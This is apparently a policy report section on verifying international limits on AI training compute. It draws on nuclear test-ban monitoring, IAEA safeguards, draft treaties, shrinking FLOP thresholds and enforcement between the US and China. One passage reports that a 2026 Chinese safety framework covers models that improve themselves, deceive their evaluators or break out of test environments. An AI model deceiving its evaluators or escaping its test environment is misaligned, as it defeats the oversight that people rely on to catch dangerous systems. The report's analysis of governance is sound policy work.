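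A shared incident database would collect reports of accidents and near misses in a common format, so that laboratories could learn from each other's failures. Existing public databases rely heavily on press reports, and companies might disclose more in confidence. The most useful entries would also be the most dangerous to share, since readers could use a report of an unrepaired software flaw to attack it. The two governments could delay sharing such entries until the flaw was fixed. The database would help with incident notification but reveal little about secret training runs.

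An analysis centre could combine satellite images, chip sales data and any records the parties provide. Like the seismic centres, it could publish regular lists of large data centres and their estimated capacity, and leave governments to judge whether anything was suspicious. It might start by using public data, as Epoch AI does. Later it could use a jointly secured data centre for sensitive computing, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests.

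Combining individually harmless records can reveal secrets. Daley warns that repeated reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. He wants each party to be able to check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. One precaution would be to have separate centres in Beijing, Washington and a third country analyse the same limited data, as in the early seismic tests. However, the 1991 results suggest that their answers would often differ.

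These services have a political advantage over rules about training. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common purpose, because members of a joint institution usually receive enough information to see that nobody is misusing its resources. That judgement covers only how the institution uses the resources it receives, so the institution might still be unable to tell whether China or the United States had left chips out of a registry.

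### What exists in 2026

The closest existing counterpart to the seismic tests is a network of national AI institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. The founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a founding member and had still not joined in December 2025, when the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

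Members have run the same tests on AI models in different countries and compared the results. In the first exercise, in 2024, they found that small differences in method could change a model's score. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The exercises give members shared methods and practice in working together. But these exercises measure how models behave, and measuring compute would require different specialists.

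The UN scientific panel on AI has Chinese and American members, though the United States voted against its appointment in February 2026. The General Assembly asked the panel to assess existing research and publish an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it. Its first report was due at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The panel provides a shared account of the science, but it has no instruments or data centre, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could identify which verification methods need testing and leave the testing to another body.

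On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development as AI systems take over more of the research. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

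The letter does not call for a pause or name a particular tool. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that its signatories disagree about what should follow. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wants laboratories to design coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

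The letter also had support from company leaders. The day after its release, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter asks for preparation before a political decision, as Sweden did in 1976. But the Group of Scientific Experts only had to describe a monitoring system, whereas tools for pacing AI are openly meant to make a slowdown possible. A government that opposes limits could more easily join a project that only develops monitoring. The US government opposes global regulation of AI, so it may find a joint project on measuring compute easier to accept than one on pacing AI. China would also have to agree, but the letter is addressed only to Washington.

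### Whether twenty years is too slow

An AI project that took as long as the seismic one would finish in the late 2040s. Daley sees the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint testing can come before a political agreement, but he says an AI version would need short cycles that participants can revise. It could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises, without waiting for a treaty conference.

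The seismic work could have taken less than twenty years. The experts produced the basic design in less than two years, and the third test was in full operation on 1 January 1995, less than two years after the decision to hold it. In between, they waited for governments to want a treaty and for communications to improve. Telex lines carried about 80 bits a second in the 1970s, and by 1991 satellite links could carry full recordings. An AI project might also have to wait for governments, but not for better communications.

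In other ways, AI verification is harder to test than seismic monitoring. The seismic network could practise on earthquakes, and the third test's centre listed 99,212 events in its bulletins, roughly 50 a day, most of which had no military significance. Inspectors could practise on large AI training runs only with a developer's help, and developers have secrets to protect. A government hiding a training run would also change its behaviour to avoid detection, which earthquakes do not do.

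The methods might become outdated during the trials. Even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, reaching a given capability at the end of a two-year trial would take only about a ninth of the compute it took at the start. A trial designed around a single threshold could therefore work technically and still be of little use. It would be better to measure how well the equipment detects runs of several sizes, on more than one generation of chips, so that negotiators can choose a threshold later.

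Counting standards and a registry format could be ready much sooner than verification hardware because they mostly require agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. States need not wait for all the methods to mature. Dahlman recalls that when states negotiated the nuclear test ban, two of its verification techniques, listening for explosions in the atmosphere and detecting radioactive gases, were still at an early stage. Negotiators included both, and researchers improved them later. But those techniques supplemented a seismic network that experts from many countries had already tested together, and no AI verification method has yet been tested that way.

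## Binding limits and inspection rights

Joint testing and shared data leave every government free to train whatever it likes. A binding rule limits that freedom by placing a legal obligation on a state's conduct, which other parties may invoke if the state breaks it. In the reference case, if the United States discovered an undeclared Chinese training run, it could object that China had broken its commitment, and the two governments would already have agreed on the consequences.

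### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists call the degree to which an arrangement works like law its legalisation. They measure it on the three dimensions that Abbott and Snidal use to distinguish hard law from soft law: obligation (whether a commitment is legally binding), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority a third party has to interpret the rule, check compliance and settle disputes). An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another.

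| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Low: a shared export policy, with no treaty | High: special restraint on missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Low: each government decides on its own exports |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High | Low: allows whatever amounts peaceful purposes justify | Low: no inspectorate |
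| New START | High | High | Low: the two parties inspected each other |
| UN Charter rules on threats to peace | High | Low: "threat to the peace" has no definition | High: the Security Council decides |
| Comprehensive nuclear safeguards | High | High | Fairly high: an agency inspects and its board judges compliance |

The reference case would be binding but would delegate little authority, because a secretariat that both governments control could hardly rule against either. It would be precise only if the parties also agreed on how to count training compute. In an earlier example, two standard methods put the same training run at 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold.

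### How nuclear safeguards grew

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspection rights took forty years to reach their present form, and the main extensions followed the discovery of a gap.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The United States then relied on secrecy, which failed when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that states share civilian nuclear technology under supervision. The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, lets it inspect projects that it assists and others that governments place under its safeguards. Technical help and inspection therefore began together, whereas the three-stage sequence for AI would put technical help first.

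Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency added larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories during the 1960s, but each agreement still applied only to particular facilities or supplies. A state could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build another out of their sight. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and other governments feared that many more states would follow.

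The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed this gap for members without nuclear weapons by requiring them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under the model agreement of the early 1970s, each state keeps national accounts of its material and inspectors check them. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage, so negotiators confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. India, which had not joined the treaty, exposed another weakness in 1974. It tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA inspection. Supplier states responded by coordinating their export rules.

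Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared buildings at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had carried out secret nuclear work elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Under the safeguards, inspectors had mainly checked whether declared material was missing and had done little to check whether the declaration was complete. The agency's samples from North Korea pointed to the same weakness in 1992 and led to the dispute over access described earlier.

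In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its nuclear activities from uranium mines to waste, including some research and equipment manufacture that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme.

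Early nuclear facility agreements correspond to checks at a declared data centre, comprehensive safeguards to a full chip inventory, and the Additional Protocol to a right to look for hidden clusters. An AI agreement would need all three from the start, because a hidden cluster is the most obvious way to cheat. Inspectors would also need access to states that the nuclear regime largely exempts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept safeguards, and they have volunteered only some civilian sites for inspection.

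### Who decides what is adequate

Inspectors need to know how much cheating they must be able to catch. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms for plutonium and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Physicists can estimate roughly how much a bomb requires, but governments had to decide what risk of failing to detect a loss that large they would accept.

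The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors to determine whether they were tests or earthquakes. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, and that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had signalled that three would be enough, and he suspected that the inspections would be a cover for spying. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

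An invented example shows what the two numbers could have meant. Suppose seismologists record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and that an inspection at the right place always finds the evidence. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the list to 20 tremors, the chances would rise to 60 and 92 per cent. Three inspections with the better instruments would be slightly more likely to expose a test than seven without them, though no calculation can settle whether a 60 per cent chance is enough.

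Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, describes how politicians fill that gap. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How useful this is depends on the geology, whether the cavity would contain the debris, and what other traces digging it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way and what a state would risk by trying.

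Splitting a training run among many small data centres could play the same part in a debate about AI. Daley expects some objections of this kind to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. Raising the standard also sharpens the trade-off between transparency and security. Negotiators could limit the argument by fixing a standard in advance, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP before it is half finished, but they would still have to defend that figure at home.

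### Four proposals for AI

Proposals for binding AI rules differ in the purpose of their limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop work towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Belfield wants frontier development to continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would allow frontier development unless tests reveal an unacceptable risk. It also summarises a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors to certify whole states, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee air safety.

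| Proposal | Threshold | Who checks | Sanction | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Loss of hardware, economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Led by the United States and China, open to all |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | 10^26 FLOP | An international AI agency, with inspections as a late step | No advanced chips | US allies, probably without China |
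| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Set and revised by AI safety institutes | The institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | States must pause the development | Must include the United States and China |
| Certification (Trager and co-authors) | 10^24 FLOP | An international organisation that certifies states | Limits on trade in AI products | Any state that meets the standards |

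MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is about one five-hundredth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval on site for each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared facility within 120 days. States could also request challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, up to 20 times a year in each country.

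A state would have five days to answer a question about its conduct and 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. If a rival noticed a two-week training run on its fourth day, inspectors could arrive by about the tenth, while it was still under way, provided that the treaty's executive council decided at once.

But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only by consensus, so each could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The AI council would also need consensus to find a breach, so a state that suspected the other of cheating would have to act alone. The draft permits this, even allowing military strikes on AI hardware, which would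 be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Belfield proposes an agency that would set safety standards, promote access to AI and monitor compliance. Only states that met its standards could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. He argues that withholding these chips would hurt because older ones soon fall behind. He concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling, look unfair to importers such as Saudi Arabia and antagonise China, but adds that it would offer a way out of existing export controls. The more basic difficulty is that an agency without China might harmonise rules among allies, but it could not tell either of the main rivals, the United States and China, what the other was training.

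The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues comes closest to regulating danger directly. Public AI safety institutes would test both civilian and military models above the threshold during development, and states would have to pause any project that the institutes found too risky. The tests are not yet reliable enough for this. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results. An institute might also have enough access only to models developed in its own country. In that case, the United States and China would each judge their own companies, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's decision not to pause.

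Under the certification plan, governments would license companies that train large models, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This is less demanding for states than foreign inspections of every site, and countries that depend on exports would have a strong reason to comply. But a certificate mainly shows that a state has suitable laws and enforces them on companies. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could pass every audit while training a model in a military data centre.

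### A limit that weakens every year

The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, so a limit of 8 kilograms stays useful for longer than a fixed FLOP limit, which weakens as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a training run two years after signing achieves what once took nine times the compute. A run just below a limit of 10^26 FLOP would then match a run of about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, which is more than the estimate for Grok 4.

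The 2026 conference version of MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, takes this threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. It measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. The last column below shows how far a limit of 10^26 would have to fall in two years to keep capability constant.

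| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | Equivalent limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the study's range | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Rounded central estimate | 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Fast end of the study's range | 5.3 times | 28 times | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Highest estimate cited earlier | 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

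Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A threshold revised every year could therefore be badly out of date a month after a revision.

The same process undermines limits on unmonitored chips. At the speed in the worked example, 16 chips would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual gains, they could reach the same capability in about 200 days, and after four years in about 22 days. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

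Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their draft would ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques. These restrictions target the advances that would weaken the compute limit, but they are harder to verify than the limit itself because a few researchers with common hardware could continue in private. To find them, the draft proposes interviews, whistleblower protection and tracking of researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they include it because they see no other way to make the limit last.

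Other proposals would revise the compute threshold over time. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes, which could also add measures other than compute. They cite one suggestion to meet yearly in Geneva and another to make revisions every couple of months. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep covering only a few frontier systems. Rising thresholds would suit an agreement meant to warn of unusually large runs, but they would make a limit on capability weaken even faster.

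A revision procedure also has to work when the parties disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old threshold by withholding approval. The Montreal Protocol avoids some of the delay in revising limits by letting its parties tighten existing timetables without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could go further and cut the limit by two-thirds each year unless both sides agreed to keep it. The rule would then stay as strict without a new agreement, but each year there would be more runs to check and more secrets exposed.

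### National laws as a base

Inspectors depend on records that someone has a legal duty to keep. In the reference case, national laws would create that duty, much as nuclear safeguards build on each state's own accounts of its nuclear material. Governments are used to inspecting private businesses. Scher and colleagues note, for example, that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

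The European Union has gone furthest towards such a base. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. A run like Grok 4's would reach that threshold after about two days, so the notice would come long before training ended. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to withdraw one from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it could produce information about American and Chinese models, but it exempts military and national security uses.

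American states have concentrated on disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required annual independent audits of developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, explain how they use outside assessors and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets safety and reporting duties. These laws could supply an international regime with records and trained officials, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties with China or any other country. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

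China requires companies to register algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These rules give officials access to developers, but they focus on services and content. A joint agreement would need a Chinese rule that applied before training began and covered models that developers did not plan to release.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is a weaker commitment because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

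An external auditor with good access might still learn more about a company than a regulator that only reads its reports. For other states, the problem is that the accord is not binding. Companies can leave it without breaking any law, and China, which is not a party, could not invoke it if an American company ignored it. Congress could make the audits legally mandatory and require auditors to check compute records. The accord would then have served as a trial for a binding rule, but the US government's opposition to global rules makes it less likely that foreign inspection would follow.

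### A response that a violator would believe

A threat deters only if the violator expects the other side to carry it out. Suppose a military strike would do a violator 1,000 units of harm, but the violator sees only a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear-armed rival would risk one. The expected harm is then 10 units. If a trade suspension would do 100 units of harm and has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the expected harm is 80 units. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a milder response can deter more.

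The nuclear regime depends on the UN Security Council for its strongest penalties. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. In a dispute about AI, the accused state might have a veto in the Council. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a veto could not stop sanctions from returning. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

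The United States and China could build a similar default into their agreement. Each would grant the other benefits, such as market access or supplies of chips and rare earths, for 90 days at a time. The benefits would expire unless both governments confirmed that they had no unresolved complaint. The United States would have to relax some export controls first, because it cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. Either side could also invent a complaint to escape a trade concession it regretted.

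Daley suggests graduated consequences, including closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. A late declaration might automatically lead to extra visits, and a confirmed secret run to the loss of trade benefits. The injured state could also threaten to stop declaring its own runs. It would probably follow through, since it would have little to lose. But both sides would then lose the warning they had joined the regime to get, as the United States and Russia did when they stopped exchanging data under New START.

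All of these penalties work best while the run is still under way, because inspectors could not confirm afterwards that every copy of the model had been deleted. Enforcement would therefore have to begin on incomplete evidence. If a site refused to admit inspectors by an agreed deadline, for example, it would have to stop its chips until it let them in, and trade benefits would lapse if the chips kept running. A government that refused only to protect a military secret would face the same penalties as one hiding a violation, so each government would have to decide before signing which sites it was willing to open.

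## Unequal ability to build and deploy AI

Mutual inspections and penalties work best between parties that can hurt each other and have similar things to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union roughly fit that description when they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI, and most other countries cannot train a frontier model at all.

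### The argument from past regimes

Anyone who expects an AI regime to form as earlier ones did is relying on an argument from analogy, which has four premises:

- The parties face a similar danger.
- They can observe similar things about each other.
- Each gains if all of them show restraint.
- Each can answer a breach in a way that hurts the violator.

The two leading AI powers share some dangers, since an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework covers the risk of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. American developers warn of the same risks. The framework is only guidance, but it shows that officials in Beijing recognise these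 risks. However, each government also fears that the other will pull ahead, and an American breakthrough would alarm China while reassuring many Americans.

The United States and China have different opportunities to observe each other, since the United States has better access to chip sales records and China can learn more from American permits and local news.

The United States can answer a breach by withholding chips, and China can answer one by withholding minerals that American industry needs, though each would also hurt itself. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned that new Chinese controls on rare earths would wreck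 the trade truce. Most other states have no comparable threat, and no large training runs of their own that they could threaten to stop declaring.

Whether each side gains from mutual restraint depends on how far ahead the leader is and how long it expects to stay there.

### Four positions

Countries differ in whether they can train frontier models, whether they make or host the chips, and whether they can widely use models trained elsewhere. Some have little ability to do any of these. The table shows what each group would gain and lose as a regime developed. A country can belong to several groups, and the United States belongs to the first three.

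| Position | Monitoring and consultation | Shared services | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains frontier models (United States, China) | Gains warning; reveals what it has noticed | Gains common data; reveals its chip stocks | Gains a right to object; gives up secret runs |
| Makes or hosts chips (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Malaysia) | Has records both rivals want; may have to take sides | Gains a say in the design of a registry; pays for record-keeping | Gains influence, because the rules need its help; may lose customers |
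| Deploys models trained by others (many middle-income countries) | Gains little unless the rivals share incident reports | Gains test results and safety advice | Gains protection from accidents; may lose access to new models |
| Can do little of either (many poorer countries) | Gains almost nothing from a private channel between rivals | Gains training and data that others pay for | Gains a vote in a broad treaty; may find it harder to catch up |

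Countries that make chips or host data centers have more influence than their own AI models would give them. For example, a registry that tracks chips from the factory onward needs Taiwan's cooperation, whatever the United States and China agree. These countries also have the most business to lose, because a strict rule would reduce sales.

Countries that only deploy models may prefer shared services to binding rules. Kenya, for example, takes part in the network of national AI institutes and can learn from its joint tests without accepting any limits. A cap on training could delay the next models these countries hope to use, although they would also benefit if the cap prevented a serious accident.

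### A leader and a follower consider the same deal

Suppose a leader and a follower consider joining the reference case for one year. The following numbers are invented:

- A surprise training run by the rival costs a state 100 units in emergency efforts to catch up. With warning, the cost falls to 40.
- The leader has a 30 per cent chance of facing such a run during the year, and the follower has a 50 per cent chance.
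- Surprising the rival is worth 20 units, and declaring the run removes that benefit.
- Monitoring costs each side 5 units in exposed secrets and disruption.

If any lead is brief, the leader gains 18 units from warning (0.3 × 60). It loses 10 by giving up its own surprises (0.5 × 20) and 5 through monitoring, for a net gain of 3. The follower gains 30 and loses 11, for a net gain of 19. Both would sign, but the leader would refuse if it lost 9 units through monitoring instead of 5.

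Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a secret run gives the leader a permanent advantage. The leader would gain 1,000 units and the follower would lose 1,000. Warning halves the chance, because the follower could speed up its own work or threaten to retaliate. Signing therefore reduces the leader's expected payoff by another 25 units (0.025 × 1,000), leaving it 22 units worse off overall, so it refuses. With these numbers, the leader would refuse if it put the chance of a permanent advantage above 0.6 per cent.

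Daley expects the leader to stay out in this case, though compensation could in principle persuade it to join. The follower now gains 44 units from the agreement, so it could offer minerals or market access worth between 22 and 44 units and leave both sides better off. This works only if the two sides roughly agree on the chance of a lasting lead. If the leader puts that chance at 20 per cent, it will want at least 97 units, while a follower that puts it at 5 per cent will still offer no more than 44.

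The follower may have its own reason to refuse. The leader would learn from a declaration that its rival was about to catch up, and might respond by tightening export controls. If the follower expected to lose more than 19 units from tighter controls, it would stay out even when the lead was brief.

The available evidence suggests that American developers' leads over Chinese ones have been brief. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The two figures are compatible because Stanford's compares scores at one moment, while Epoch AI's measures how long Chinese developers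 took to reach a level that American ones had already reached.

But the leader's decision depends on what its officials expect, and past gaps may be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems begin to speed up their own development. Qi reports that Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. That goal is compatible with accepting warning, because the reference case does not limit the size of declared runs, but it is less compatible with giving a rival time to respond.

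### Distinguishability and integration

The technology can make an agreement hard to check even when both sides would gain from it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain this for technologies that have both military and civilian uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions need different production methods, where owners deploy them, and how quickly owners could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but many military drones look like commercial ones. When the difference is hard to see, states need more monitoring to tell the two uses apart.

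Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to spread furthest. Integration worsens the transparency-security trade-off because an inspection can reveal more than the activity being inspected. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products, while an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks because nuclear technology is powerful but isolated.

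Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some changed category over time, the classification produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements usually rely on states' own monitoring or restricted inspections |
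| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: agreements may need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the last group a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but cannot afford what inspectors would learn.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. Early military and civilian satellites differed in design and purpose, and American officials thought they could recognise a weapon in orbit by their own means. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but set up no way to verify the ban there. By the 1970s, civilian spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations and commerce.

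Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle would never serve as a weapon. Bad relations alone cannot explain the first failure, because the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979. But either side may also have wanted to keep anti-satellite weapons, which would also have prevented a ban.

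The change in missile talks between 1964 and 1972 is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise changes in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos while space launchers used large, well-known sites above ground. The satellites and the rockets changed over the same years, so this case cannot show which change mattered more.

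### The Biological Weapons Convention

Vaynman and Volpe find only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Peaceful and hostile work can use the same equipment. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

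The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly hidden behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft. The disputes concerned commercial confidentiality, research on defence against biological attack, and export controls, so the obstacles went beyond the nature of biotechnology.

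Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since only an agreement with working inspections would count against it. The groups are also small, and Vaynman and Volpe had to judge which group each technology belonged in.

For AI, the convention is a warning that a government that trusts an unverified rule may prepare less than it would have without one.

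### Where AI compute fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to tell apart from civilian AI, because the difference will lie in the code. They also expect AI to spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. They conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

Their evidence does not directly cover compute, because they left out components such as microprocessors, which are neither weapons nor weapon platforms. They say most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, but they also note that states had little reason to limit them. A government that fears a rival's training runs may have a reason to limit compute.

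Daley puts compute between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to notice, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once, so inspectors could learn about all three.

Because a FLOP threshold applies equally to military and civilian runs, inspectors need not decide what a model is for. They still have to distinguish training from inference and declared work from hidden work. The methods described earlier make this easier, but the results are far from certain. A rule this broad also burdens companies that pose no military threat, though they could probably accept having to declare a run more easily than a limit on its size.

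Large data centres therefore resemble warships and aircraft, which observers can recognise but cannot inspect closely without risking the exposure of secrets. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe addressed this risk by restricting when and where inspectors could look. An AI agreement could similarly admit inspectors to the halls containing the chips but not to the offices. The computations inside the chips are closer to biotechnology, and restricting access to the building would not protect the secrets in the code.

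Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot regulate a capability. Bessent described one such rule in November 2026, the understanding that humans should take part in military AI decisions. Such a rule requires no chip inventory, but other states would usually notice a violation only after the harm was done, so it cannot provide the warning that the reference case is meant to give.

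### Deployment after training

A regime built on verifying training runs covers the few countries that create frontier models but does little to cover the many that use them. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run or adapt them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A country that has never trained a large model could therefore obtain one of similar quality soon after the leaders did.

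National rules have the same weakness. Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service, and a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

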